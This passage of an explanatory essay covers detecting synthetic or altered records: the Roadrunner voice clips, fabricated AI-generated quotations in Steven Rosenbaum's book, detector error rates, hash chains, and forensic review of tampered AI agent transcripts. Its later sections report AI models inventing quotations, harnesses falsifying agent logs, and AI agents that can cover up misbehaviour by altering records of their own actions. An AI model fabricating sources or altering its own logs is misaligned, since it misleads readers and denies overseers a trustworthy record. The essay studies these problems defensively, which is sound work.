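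Doubt about a record also gives people a chance to disown its genuine contents. The "liar's dividend" is the benefit a person gets by falsely calling real evidence fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments on it with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of political scandals, then saw different responses from the politician. Some responses stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, while others blamed opponents to rally supporters.

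Politicians won more support by falsely claiming misinformation than by staying silent or apologizing. This worked even on supporters of the opposing party, according to the researchers' summary for Brookings, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes this election year*. The false claims worked mainly against written reports, and in most cases had no detectable effect against video. They also didn't reduce trust in the media, which surprised the researchers. *Cry fake news and gain support*, another summary of the study, suggests that trust may already have been too low to fall much. In one experiment, a fact-check removed the politician's advantage.

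A follow-up by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) describes the video results as inconclusive. Appeals to uncertainty did no better than silence, but rallying supporters showed some signs of working. The usual explanation is that people find it hard to disbelieve what they have seen, though this may get easier as they become used to convincing fakes.

The politicians in these experiments could not point to any admitted edits. Someone embarrassed by a genuine clip would have a better excuse if the archive were known to contain three synthetic ones, because part of the excuse would be true. The admission should lower the audience's confidence in the clip, but the denial should barely affect it, because a guilty person would deny the clip about as readily as an innocent one.

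Identifying some of the fakes can make people trust the rest too much. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues reported an "implied truth effect" in experiments with news headlines. People who saw warnings on some false headlines rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The first group seemed to assume that an unmarked headline had passed a check.

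Neville may have done something similar for the rest of the narration by identifying the email. A little more trust is justified. If the film has 101 lines of narration and three are synthetic, identifying one lowers the chance that each of the others is synthetic from about 3% to 2%. But it does not mean that anyone has checked the others. In Pennycook's experiments, the effect disappeared when some of the true headlines were labeled as verified by fact-checkers, because people could then tell verified headlines from unchecked ones. The equivalent for *Roadrunner* would be a list of the lines that somebody has matched to a tape.

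## Can the edits be found afterwards?

Neville has not published a list showing which tape each line in *Roadrunner* came from, so in 2021 the voice-security company Pindrop analysed the soundtrack to try to find the synthetic lines. It flagged two clips besides the email. They may well be the right ones, but nobody outside the production can confirm it.

### Pindrop's search of the soundtrack

Pindrop's *Are Deepfakes the Rising Threat in Fraud?* (2021) describes the method:

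1. Pindrop processed the soundtrack to remove noise and make the speech more prominent.
2. It ran the parts containing speech through a machine-learning detector, which looks for traces that voice-generating software leaves behind. Elie Khoury, the company's director of research, said that people can hear some of these traces but need technical help to find others.
3. The detector gave every four-second segment of speech a score from 1 to 100.
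4. Pindrop reviewed the 30 segments with the highest scores.
5. It discarded the false alarms. In some segments, viewers could see Bourdain's lips moving. In others, standard forensic techniques revealed conventional sound processing, heavy music or background noise.
6. Three clips remained, including the email. Together they lasted less than 50 seconds.

Pindrop also pointed to a passage about halfway through the film, in which Bourdain says that a lot of chefs and writers share a "relentless instinct to fuck up a good thing." The same wording appears in a 2016 interview marking his 60th birthday. This fits Neville's account of synthesising words that Bourdain had written or said but for which no audio was available. However, the narration draws partly on audiobooks, and every line from those also has a printed source, which weakens the match as evidence of synthesis.

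Footage of Bourdain saying the words on screen is a good reason to discard a segment. Music is a weaker reason, because it only explains how a genuine line might have got a high score, and an editor can just as easily put music over a synthetic line.

Even a film with no synthetic speech has 30 highest-scoring segments. Pindrop also knew from Neville's interview that it was looking for two more clips, so its total of three is weak evidence that there were no others. Three clips of nearly 50 seconds would fill about 12 segments. If all 12 were among the top 30, the other 18 were false alarms.

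Pindrop overstated its result when it wrote that its experts "do know" where the lines are. Neville has still not named them. He could confirm the result by doing so, as could the software company if it kept a record of what it generated. A tape of Bourdain speaking one of the suspected lines would show that Pindrop was wrong about that line.

Pindrop sells voice-fraud detection to call centres, so it had a commercial reason to announce a success. Its chief technology officer, Collin Davis, called the search "a new way to validate our technology." Validating a detector requires knowing which segments are synthetic, and Pindrop knew of only one, the email. The detector ranked the email among its top 30 segments, which is encouraging but limited evidence that it works.

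### When half the alarms are false

A detector can be right about almost every segment and still raise as many false alarms as true ones, because genuine segments are much more common. Suppose a soundtrack has 1,000 segments of speech, 12 of them synthetic. A detector catches 90% of synthetic segments and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. On average, it flags 10.8 of the 12 synthetic segments and 9.9 of the 988 genuine ones. A flagged segment therefore has only a 52% chance of being synthetic.

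Catching more of the fakes would hardly raise the chance that a flagged segment is fake. If the detector caught all 12, that chance would rise to only 55%. If it still caught 90% but wrongly flagged just one genuine segment in 1,000, the chance would be about 92%.

A flag is also more likely to be correct on a line that was already suspect. In the earlier invented example, ten lines of narration existed in writing but had no known tape, and each had a 20% chance of being synthetic. If the same detector gave one score per line, a flag would raise that chance to about 96%. A researcher should therefore look for tapes and printed sources first, then use the detector mainly on the lines she cannot trace.

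A low score is reassuring only if the detector is good at catching the kind of fake in question. With the 90% detector, an unflagged segment from the soundtrack has about a one in 800 chance of being synthetic, down from 1.2%. But the 90% figure comes from the fakes used to test the detector. A film-maker who has a newer voice model and throws away any take that sounds wrong may produce fakes that the detector catches only 20% of the time. An unflagged segment would then have nearly a 1% chance of being synthetic, only slightly lower than the 1.2% before the search.

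Even the 90% detector would probably miss at least one of the 12 synthetic segments. If its misses are independent, it has only a 28% chance of catching them all. That risk is acceptable for quoting one line, but not for declaring the rest of the film genuine.

A detector of synthetic speech may also miss other kinds of editing, so a recording that passes may still have been altered. Pindrop once analysed a 46-second recording in 11 segments and scored eight of them as live speech. It concluded, with 97% certainty, that someone had altered the recording but that it lacked the definitive features of AI-generated speech.

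### Asking the people quoted

Pindrop points out that a call-centre caller who triggers a false alarm can clear it up by giving more security information. Nobody can ask Bourdain whether he said a line. But reporters found the false quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a 2026 book about AI by the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum, by questioning several of the people quoted in it.

Rosenbaum used ChatGPT and Claude in researching, writing and editing *The Future of Truth*, and said so in the acknowledgments. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) recalls that five days after the book came out, the New York Times reporter Ben Mullin asked him for the source of one quotation. Rosenbaum had attributed it to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military research agency.

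The Times then asked named people about quotations in the parts of the book it had reviewed. Its report, which also ran as the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, found more than half a dozen that were false or misattributed, in several different ways:

- The technology journalist Kara Swisher said she had never said the words Rosenbaum attributed to her.
- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations supposedly from her book *How Emotions Are Made* were not in it, and that they were scientifically wrong as well.
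- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words Rosenbaum quoted, but in a 2023 radio interview and not in the book he cited.
- The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first part of a quotation as his but not the second.

On 18 May 2026 Rosenbaum acknowledged "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes" and said he had started his own investigation. His readers were in much the same position as the viewers of *Roadrunner*, except that Rosenbaum did not know where the remaining errors were either. He had to check the book before he could end the uncertainty by publishing a list.

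By October the number had grown from a handful to 26 quotations that "didn't hold up under scrutiny." *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), the notes to a podcast interview, puts the number of fabricated quotations at about 20. That lower number may leave out genuine quotations with the wrong source, like Broussard's. Rosenbaum paid for a page-by-page correction and has published a revised edition. It quotes Swisher correctly, and he texted her to make sure.

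The book has more than 400 citations, but dividing 26 by 400 would not give the share of quotations that are contaminated. A citation can support a statistic or a paraphrase rather than a quotation, so the book could have more or fewer than 400 quotations.

Owners of the first edition may be able to find false quotations by comparing it with the revised edition. Any quotation that Rosenbaum removed or reworded is suspect, although some of these changes will be harmless. The comparison will not reveal false quotations that he missed.

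About 30 people worked on the book, according to Harbinger, and it went through five rounds of editing with more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum says that they caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source, but missed some that read smoothly. The fabrications that remained were in effect the most plausible ones. Another careful reading would probably have found few of them, because the editors had already missed them several times.

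Rosenbaum also says that the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, a quotation he had copied accurately could have become wrong before the book went to press. An author who lets an AI revise the text therefore has to check the quotations again in the final version, even if someone checked them all at the start.

### Why quotations are easier to check than paraphrases

A quotation is a claim that a particular person used particular words, usually in a particular place. A reader who has the cited book can search it for those words without having to judge whether the author would agree with them. Rosenbaum now advises people to open every link an AI gives them and confirm that the exact words are on the page.

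If a quotation is missing from the cited source, the reader knows that the citation is wrong but not that the quotation is false. Broussard's words were not in *Artificial Unintelligence*, but she had said them on the radio. Asking the supposed speaker is less conclusive than searching a book, because hardly anyone has a record of everything they have said. McIntyre was careful to add "to my knowledge" when he denied having used the disputed phrase. People also have a motive to disown an embarrassing remark, though none of the four seems to have had much to gain by it. Nobody can ask the anonymous DARPA researcher without first finding out who it was.

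Paraphrases are harder to check than quotations because many wordings can fairly represent a view. McIntyre said the ideas in the passages the Times showed him were "concordant with my work", and that the disputed wording would probably have been acceptable without quotation marks. If Rosenbaum had left the marks out, the same machine-made sentence would have been a defensible summary, and no search could have exposed it.

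Inaccurate paraphrases are harder to find than invented quotations. Barrett objected to the substance of what Rosenbaum attributed to her, because she does not regard emotions as reactions at all. Anyone with a copy of her book could have found that the quotations weren't in it, but it took someone who knew her work well to see that the substance was wrong. An audit of a book's quotations can therefore find most of the invented ones and still miss inaccurate summaries, even if the same AI wrote both.

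### How accurate detectors are now

Pindrop now sells a tool that scores recordings segment by segment, with an advertised accuracy of 99%. That figure alone is hard to interpret, because in the example of 1,000 segments, a program that called every segment genuine would be 98.8% accurate without finding any synthetic ones. If Pindrop's 99% applied equally to synthetic and genuine speech, its tool would flag about 12 synthetic segments and 10 genuine ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

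Audio detectors in general have done worse in independent tests on realistic material. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from genuine recordings, open-source audio detectors scored 48% lower on this material than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts.

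Partly synthetic recordings are harder to detect, and they matter most for unlocated edits. Scoring short segments helps because a few synthetic seconds are no longer averaged with the rest of a long recording. Pindrop used this approach on an election announcement that mixed real and synthetic voices, counting scores above 60 as synthetic and scores below 40 as free of AI. But if someone replaces a single word, most of a four-second segment is still genuine. *PartialEdit*, a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, found that detectors trained on an older collection of partly fake speech failed on passages altered with newer speech-editing models.

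Text detectors have improved more clearly. A 2023 study of 14 tools found them "neither accurate nor reliable", according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. Pangram, a detector that CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) describes as popular among journalists, claims 99.98% accuracy. In a 2025 working paper, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that it almost never mistook human text for AI text, or the reverse, in their test passages, including short ones.

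Those tests compared human writing with AI writing, but much text now mixes the two. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Saha and Feizi used AI to polish human-written passages to varying degrees. Detectors often flagged passages that AI had barely changed and were poor at telling light polishing from heavy rewriting.

The technology magazine WIRED faced this problem after it published an excerpt from Rosenbaum's book and a reader complained that it looked "blatantly AI-written." According to AI Directory, three detectors suggested that the excerpt was probably AI-generated, and Pangram rated the full book 53% AI-generated and another 9% as likely AI-assisted. Rosenbaum said he had used AI for research, brainstorming, structure and "language refinement", but that the excerpt was not unedited AI text. WIRED acknowledged that detectors can be wrong, but retracted the excerpt because it does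 not publish AI-written work and could not establish how he had written this piece.

The magazine in effect resolved the doubt against Rosenbaum, which was reasonable, since he knew how he had worked and gave unclear answers about whether he had copied and edited AI text. But the 53% figure doesn't help locate the 26 bad quotations, because an AI can polish a paragraph without changing an accurate quotation, and an author can type an invented quotation into a paragraph that is otherwise his own.

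### Estimating the share without finding the items

Researchers can estimate how much of a large collection is AI-written without deciding whether any particular document is. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) presents a way to do this for peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on one another's papers. Liang and colleagues thought detectors too unstable to classify the reviews one at a time, so they relied on differences in how often people and AI systems use particular words.

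1. They took the instructions that human reviewers had received and gave them to a language model, which wrote a comparable set of AI reviews.
2. From reviews of known human or AI authorship, they estimated how often each word appears in each kind of text.
3. They tested the method on artificial collections in which they knew the proportion of AI text.
4. They then looked for the proportion that best explained the words in the real collection.

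If *s* is the AI-written share of a mixed collection, and P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of a sentence x in human and AI writing, then the probability of x in the collection is (1 − *s*)P(x) + *s*Q(x). Researchers estimate *s* by finding the value that makes the whole collection most probable. In practice, they add up the logarithm of this expression for all the sentences and choose the *s* that gives the highest total. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) explains how to calculate P and Q for a sentence. For each word on a fixed list, the researcher takes the probability that the word appears if it is in the sentence, or the probability that it doesn't appear if it is not, and then multiplies these probabilities together.

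An example with one word and invented figures shows why this works. Suppose that people use "intricate" in 1% of their sentences, an AI uses it in 5%, and it appears in 2% of the sentences in a collection. The AI-written share *s* must satisfy 0.01(1 − *s*) + 0.05*s* = 0.02, so *s* is 25%. With 100,000 sentences, random variation would move that estimate by only about two percentage points either way. But the word doesn't reliably identify which sentences the AI wrote. A sentence containing "intricate" has a 62.5% chance of being AI-written, and a sentence without it has a 24% chance. Real studies use many words, which makes the estimate of the share much more precise.

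The same arithmetic can correct a detector's total. In the soundtrack example, the detector flagged about 20.7 of 1,000 segments. Anyone who knew its error rates could work out that about 12 segments were synthetic, without knowing which flags were right. For one film the estimate is rough, because the number of false alarms could easily be three higher or lower by chance.

Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for several AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. In a 2025 follow-up on scientific papers, they found the share had reached about 22% in computer science by September 2024, compared with at most 9% in mathematics. Both results are now too old to be good guides to current writing, but the method is still in use. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model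 era* (2026) applies it to the sentences within individual papers and reports that the method's error in earlier tests was below 3.5%. Proofreading by an AI raised the estimates only slightly.

The estimates depend on an accurate benchmark for human writing. Suppose researchers in one field have always used "intricate" in 2% of their sentences. Applying the general figure of 1% would suggest that AI wrote a quarter of their work, even if it wrote none. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* tests for this error by running the method on publications from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when the true share of AI writing should have been close to zero. It also compares a single benchmark for everyone with separate benchmarks for each country and field, then applies both to publications from 2025.

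Such an estimate could help set the ceiling that a proportional discount needs, if the record is large and a substantial share of it is AI-written. An error of two or three percentage points matters little if the share is 20%, but it would be several times larger than a share of 0.3%. The method measures how much of the text reads like AI writing, not how much of it is false. Rosenbaum's 26 bad quotations would hardly have changed the frequency of any word in his book.

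## Audit logs and AI transcripts after proven tampering

Pindrop had to infer from the sound of *Roadrunner* which lines were synthetic, because nobody had prepared the film for such a search. The keeper of a computer log can make later edits detectable by giving an outsider the right fingerprints (hashes) of the log. Any later edit will then cause a mismatch, and a reviewer does not have to allow for false alarms as she would with a statistical detector. With enough fingerprints, she can often narrow the edit down to a few entries.

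### Hashes, chains and checkpoints

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always produce the same hash, but changing a comma produces a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find other data that produce a given hash. Someone who keeps an entry's hash can later check whether the entry has changed, without keeping a copy of it.

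In a hash chain, the system computes each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on everything before it. If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 100, anyone who recomputes the chain will get hashes that differ from the stored ones from entry 40 onward.

A hash chain alone offers little protection against the person who keeps it. He can change entry 40, recompute every hash from there on, and present a chain with no mismatches. To prevent this, someone else has to hold a checkpoint, a fingerprint of the record's state at a known time, where the keeper cannot change it. If he lodged the hash of entry 100 with an outside notary before changing entry 40, the new chain's hash for entry 100 will not match the notary's copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about append-only logs, which let people add entries but not change old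 ones. If the operator of an AI agent also runs the log, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

A Merkle tree is more flexible. The system hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single "root" hash remains. If an outsider holds the root for 16 entries, the keeper can prove that entry 5 belongs to the log by showing the entry and four other hashes, one from each level below the root. The outsider recomputes the root from these and never has to see the other 15 entries, which may be confidential. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites the computer scientists Crosby and Wallach's result that 3 kilobytes of proof were enough for a log of 80 million events.

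Linked hashes and Merkle trees are established techniques. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of AI agents, traces linked hashes back to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping documents. Merkle trees also underlie Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

### Finding where a database was altered

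A failed comparison with a checkpoint shows that something before the checkpoint has changed, but not where, which leaves the reviewer in the same position as a viewer of *Roadrunner* after Neville's admission. Kyriacos Pavlou and Richard Snodgrass of the University of Arizona worked out several ways to narrow down the location. Their main examples involve people altering databases by hand, but the methods would work equally well on a machine's edits, because a hash depends only on the data.

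*Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering* (Pavlou and Snodgrass, 2008) describes a database that never discards old data. It hashes each transaction into a chain and regularly sends the latest hash to an outside notary. At longer intervals, a separate program rehashes everything and checks with the notary whether the result still matches. In one example, the database sends a hash every two days and the program runs a full check every six.

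If a check fails, the edit must have happened since the last successful check, so the analyst can date it to within six days. To locate it in the database, she rehashes the data from the beginning up to each point the notary has on file. If the hash matches up to day 16 but not up to day 18, for example, someone has altered data that entered the database between those days.

This simple method finds only the oldest edit, because every hash after that point also fails. Pavlou and Snodgrass (2013), in *Generalizing Database Forensics*, compare it with another of their algorithms, a3D. That algorithm notarises hashes arranged in a binary tree and can find several edits without flagging unaltered data. But it needs more hashes, which increases the notary fees.

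The Tiled Bitmap algorithm uses fewer hashes but accepts some uncertainty. It divides the log into stretches called tiles and stores a few overlapping hashes for each. A simplified version with 16 entries shows how the overlap helps. The entries are numbered from 0 to 15 in binary, so entry 5 is 0101 and entry 6 is 0110. For each of the four digit positions, one hash covers the eight entries with a 0 there and another covers the eight with a 1. An outsider holds the resulting eight hashes.

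If someone changes entry 5 alone, one hash in each pair fails, and together the failures give the entry's number in binary, 0101. The reviewer can then be certain where the edit is without knowing in advance that there was only one, because a second altered entry's number would differ from the first in at least one digit, and both hashes for that digit would fail.

Now imagine that someone changes entries 5 and 6:

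| Digit position | Hash of entries with 0 | Hash of entries with 1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fails | Matches | Every altered entry starts with 0 |
| Second | Matches | Fails | Every altered entry has 1 here |
| Third | Fails | Fails | At least one has 0 and at least one has 1 |
| Fourth | Fails | Fails | At least one has 0 and at least one has 1 |

The altered entries' binary numbers must begin with 01, so only entries 4, 5, 6 and 7 (0100, 0101, 0110 and 0111) could have been altered. The reviewer can be sure that nobody has changed the other 12. Without the hashes, a reader who knew that two entries had been edited could only have assigned each of the 16 a 12.5% chance of being altered.

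If she knows that there were exactly two edits, she can infer that the altered entries differ in both of their last two binary digits, so they are either 5 and 6 or 4 and 7. If she then finds an independent copy of entry 5 that matches the log, she knows that 4 and 7 are the altered ones. If she doesn't know the number of edits, the same copy still proves that someone altered 4 and 7, but 6 remains in doubt.

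If someone changes both entry 0 and entry 15, which differ in every binary digit, all eight hashes fail and the method rules out none of the 16 entries.

The published algorithm, described in *The Tiled Bitmap Forensic Analysis Algorithm* (Pavlou and Snodgrass, 2010), uses fewer hashes than this version but leaves larger candidate sets. It uses one hash for the whole tile and, for each digit, one hash of the entries with a 0 in that position. Sixteen entries therefore need five hashes instead of eight. Changes to entries 5 and 6 would leave eight candidates (4 to 7 and 12 to 15). A change to entry 5 alone would leave four, unless the reviewer knew there had been only one edit.

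Pavlou and Snodgrass illustrate the algorithm with an invented case of human tampering. A doctor reveals a patient's confidential information to an insurance company in hour 30, an hour before the patient signs the form allowing it. In hour 51, a friend who runs the database backdates the form to hour 28. The database passes a check at hour 48 but fails one at hour 64, so the tampering happened between them. The tile hashes place the altered data in hours 17 to 32, then narrow the candidates to hours 27, 28, 31 and 32. The security officer can use backup tapes to rule out hours 27 and 32.

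The backdated form amounts to an insertion in hour 28 and a deletion in hour 31, and the algorithm finds both because it groups entries by the hour. If it grouped them by their position in the log, one inserted entry would shift all the later ones into different groups and make many genuine entries look altered. The result also depends on the tapes, which are an independent anchor only if the friend who altered the database could not alter them too.

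### False entries with valid hashes

A matching hash shows that an entry has not changed since the system hashed it, but the entry may have been false from the start. A hash of the finished *Roadrunner* would show that the film had not changed since its release, but the hashed file would still contain the three synthetic lines. Similarly, a hash chain in the Post Office's Horizon system would have included any transactions that Fujitsu staff inserted through the system itself.

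Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this problem with AI agents. An agent is a language model that can take actions. It runs inside a harness, a program that passes messages between the model and its tools and saves a record of the run. The researchers added a hash chain to the record of one harness, then made the harness falsify the record as it wrote it. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain verified all 28 records.

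Hashes also cannot reveal an event that never reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent records, states that completeness is not one of its goals. Such gaps already occur by accident. Dai and colleagues found that the harness SWE-agent, which they ran unmodified, sometimes rejected a model's reply because it contained several tool calls, then saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, this or a similar fault left tool calls out of 19 of 28 records, and nothing in those records indicated that anything was missing.

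*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that better signatures and checkpoints cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose a company says a person approved every email its agent sent in March. In one possible history, the claim is true and the agent's log supports it. In another, the agent also sent an unapproved email that the log omits, and everything else is the same. The log, its hashes and any checkpoints of it are identical in both histories, so a reviewer who relies on them alone has to reach the same verdict in both. A verdict that the claim is true would be wrong in the second history. To confirm the claim, the reviewer needs a record from another source in which the extra email would appear.

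A smaller gap is that an intruder can alter a database and change it back before the next check, and the check will still succeed. Pavlou and Snodgrass don't count this as corruption, because the data end up as they should be. That is reasonable for a database manager, but anyone who relied on the altered entry in the meantime was still misled.

### Who can write each part of a transcript

An agent's transcript combines parts from different sources into what looks like one continuous record. Copies of some parts also exist elsewhere, often with the provider, the company that runs the model.

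| Part of the transcript | Who can write it | Where a second copy may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer and the harness | The developer's earlier versions; the provider's log of requests |
| User turns | The user, anyone else using the account, and the harness | The user's own device; the provider's log |
| Model turns | The model, a developer who puts words in its turn, and the harness | The provider's log of replies |
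| Reasoning, or a summary of it | The model, the provider if it supplies only a summary, and the harness | The provider's log |
| Tool calls, such as a request to send an email | The model and the harness | The provider's log; the log of the service that received the request |
| Tool results, such as the text of a web page | The tool, the page's author and the harness | The service's log; the provider's log, if the harness passed the result to the model |

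The harness appears in every row because it saves the whole transcript, whoever produced the words. Anyone who can edit the saved file can also change any part of it. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three had an append-only log that the framework wrote itself, and the other thirteen lacked even that.

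The model provider's copies of an agent's model calls are valuable because the agent's operator cannot change them. Dai and colleagues kept their own log of the messages passing between harness and model. For one set of runs, they also retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, which matched their log exactly. But the provider only has copies of what passed through the model. The last tool result in a run usually doesn't go back to the model, so someone could alter it in the transcript without contradicting the provider's copies.

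A provider's copy can also be an accurate record of false information. In another experiment, the researchers intercepted software test results and changed failures to passes before they reached the model or the record. The transcript matched the messages to the model, but both were wrong. The researchers could still identify all 11 falsified results because a separate log of the programs running on the computer showed that the tests had failed. The provider's copy is therefore the best evidence of what the model read and wrote, but the computer or service that carried out an action is a better source for what happened.

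AI agents can sometimes alter the records of their own actions. But Rein (2026), writing for the evaluator METR in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judges that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning traces. Rein still recommends protecting the systems that record agents' work as critical security infrastructure.

### Reviewing a transcript after tampering

Once someone has established that a transcript contains edits, a reviewer can work through it in four stages:

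1. **Find the last good checkpoint.** Rehash the transcript up to each checkpoint that an outsider holds. Nobody has changed the entries before the latest match since the outsider received that checkpoint. Later entries are the candidate set, unless partial hashes narrow it further.
2. **Sort the candidates by who could have written them.** Someone who could edit the saved file could have changed any candidate. Someone who could only plant text on a web page could have written one tool result, although the model's later turns may be genuine responses to it.
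3. **Compare the candidates with independent anchors, in both directions.** A tool call that the receiving service never logged may be an insertion. A request in the service's log that is absent from the transcript may be an omission.
4. **Mark the rest as unverified.** This means only that nobody has confirmed them, so the reviewer should also say which missing record would settle each one.

Zhao gives an invented example of how these comparisons can turn out. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao turns this into a checkable claim that, for every email with an attachment in March, a signed-in person had already given permission for that recipient and that attachment. The agent's log records what it sent, an authorisation server records the permissions, and the mail gateway records the deliveries.

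For one email, the three records agree. A second went to a press address. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in the chat window, but the server's log shows no permission for it. If that log is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim. The firm has lost the server's log for the hour of a third email, so nobody can tell whether it had permission. The gateway also shows a fourth email from the agent's account. The agent's log doesn't mention it, although the log's signatures and hash chain are valid. The agent may have sent it by another route, or a person may have used the same account.

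This is a sensible way to handle missing entries, but it needs to change when the log may contain invented ones. Zhao's proofs assume that the agent and its operators may leave actions out of their log but never record an action that did not happen. That assumption is no longer safe after proven tampering. The gateway can show that the press email left the firm, but people share the account, so the evidence that the agent sent it comes from the agent's own log. If an intruder could have planted that entry, the reviewer should treat the sender as unknown, as with the fourth email. A gateway record of which program sent the message would resolve both cases.

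Comparing two records also works far better than rereading one. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 transcripts, then had three people read each altered or original copy and judge whether it had been changed. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered transcripts and 10% of the originals. If one transcript in ten had an edit, a flag from such a panel would be right only about 29% of the time. The AI reader that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of the altered transcripts and 5% of the originals. The researchers also compared transcripts from another set of runs with a log kept outside the harness, using rules they had fixed before the runs began. This comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered transcripts.

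Comparisons of this kind remove much of the doubt that a proportional discount would spread over the whole transcript. There is a good case for counting doubt about the remaining unverified entries against the operator, as the Massachusetts court did with the state after Dookhan's misconduct. The operator chose where to send the agent's actions and whether to lodge checkpoints, while a customer disputing a transcript controlled neither. Counting the doubt this way would decide who should lose the dispute, but it would not establish what the agent did.

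### Asking the model which words were its own

The model itself is another possible source of evidence about a transcript. Someone could show it the transcript and ask which of its supposed turns it really wrote. The answer may be useful because models have some ability to recognise words that other people have placed in their turns.

In a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers showed a Claude model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the answer themselves with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When they asked the model whether it had meant to say that, it usually replied that the word was an accident.

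In a second version, the researchers altered the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They added a pattern associated with bread before the point where "bread" appeared. The model then accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the word had no similar effect. They ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, and concluded that the model was partly checking the word against an internal record of what it had been about to say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but the researchers called models' introspective abilities in general "highly unreliable and context-dependent."

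Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this is introspection. They argue that models may be responding to surface cues in such experiments, and that behaviour alone cannot settle the question. A reviewer can still use the model's answers if they are reliable, whether or not they come from introspection.

So far, models are not reliable enough at recognizing tampering with their own output. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between options such as independent and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that each model answered consistently across different phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice and asked the model whether anyone had tampered with its output. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their type, and never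 flagged its own unaltered output as tampered with. It did worst on complete earlier turns, which are what a forger would most naturally insert into a stored transcript.

In that experiment, the model's denial that it had written a turn was strong evidence of an insertion, but its claim to have written one was almost worthless as evidence that the turn was genuine. If a turn had a 50% chance of being fake and the model would disown only 9% of fakes, its claim to have written the turn would raise the chance that it was genuine from 50% to about 52%. More explicit prompting greatly improved detection of one type of insertion, inserted reasoning, to as much as 95%.

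A model's denial can be worthless in a different setting. When Wang and colleagues used transcripts of coding work, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Some other models were more willing to claim successful work than failures. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited hidden formatting tags as a reason for its answers. A testing tool had added the tags to some messages when reloading them, and removing them changed the results substantially. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer would need to test them on the same kind of transcript, with known insertions, before relying on their answers.

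A model's behaviour may be a better clue to tampering than its answers. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as assistants are more certain of the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. The difference was negligible in the smallest models tested and grew with size. A reviewer who could run the same model might measure this certainty turn by turn. However, a forger who changed only a name or a number in a long turn would probably barely change the measurement.

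A more basic problem is that a model generally has no memory of an earlier conversation and has to reread the saved text. Its answer about whether it wrote a turn depends on whether it would have written those words in that context, and the context comes from the same doubtful transcript. A forger who rewrote the user's question to suit a planted answer would presumably make the answer look natural to the model, much as adding the bread pattern did in Anthropic's experiment. The model's recognition of its own words is therefore useful for choosing which turns to check first, but it isn't independent evidence that a turn is authentic.

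### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what people use it for or which product contains it.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the deadlines in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Zhao reports that in September 2026 a European logging standard was awaiting approval and an international one had reached its final draft.

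Zhao mainly criticizes Article 12 for requiring logs without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore log every event its agent reported, and a customer would still have only the company's word that the log was complete. Zhao suggests that official guidance should require a named second writer, such as a mail gateway, for each important kind of action, and regular comparisons between the two records. If companies did this before a dispute arose, a reviewer could check a doubtful transcript against the second record.

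## Training data with unidentified synthetic or altered entries

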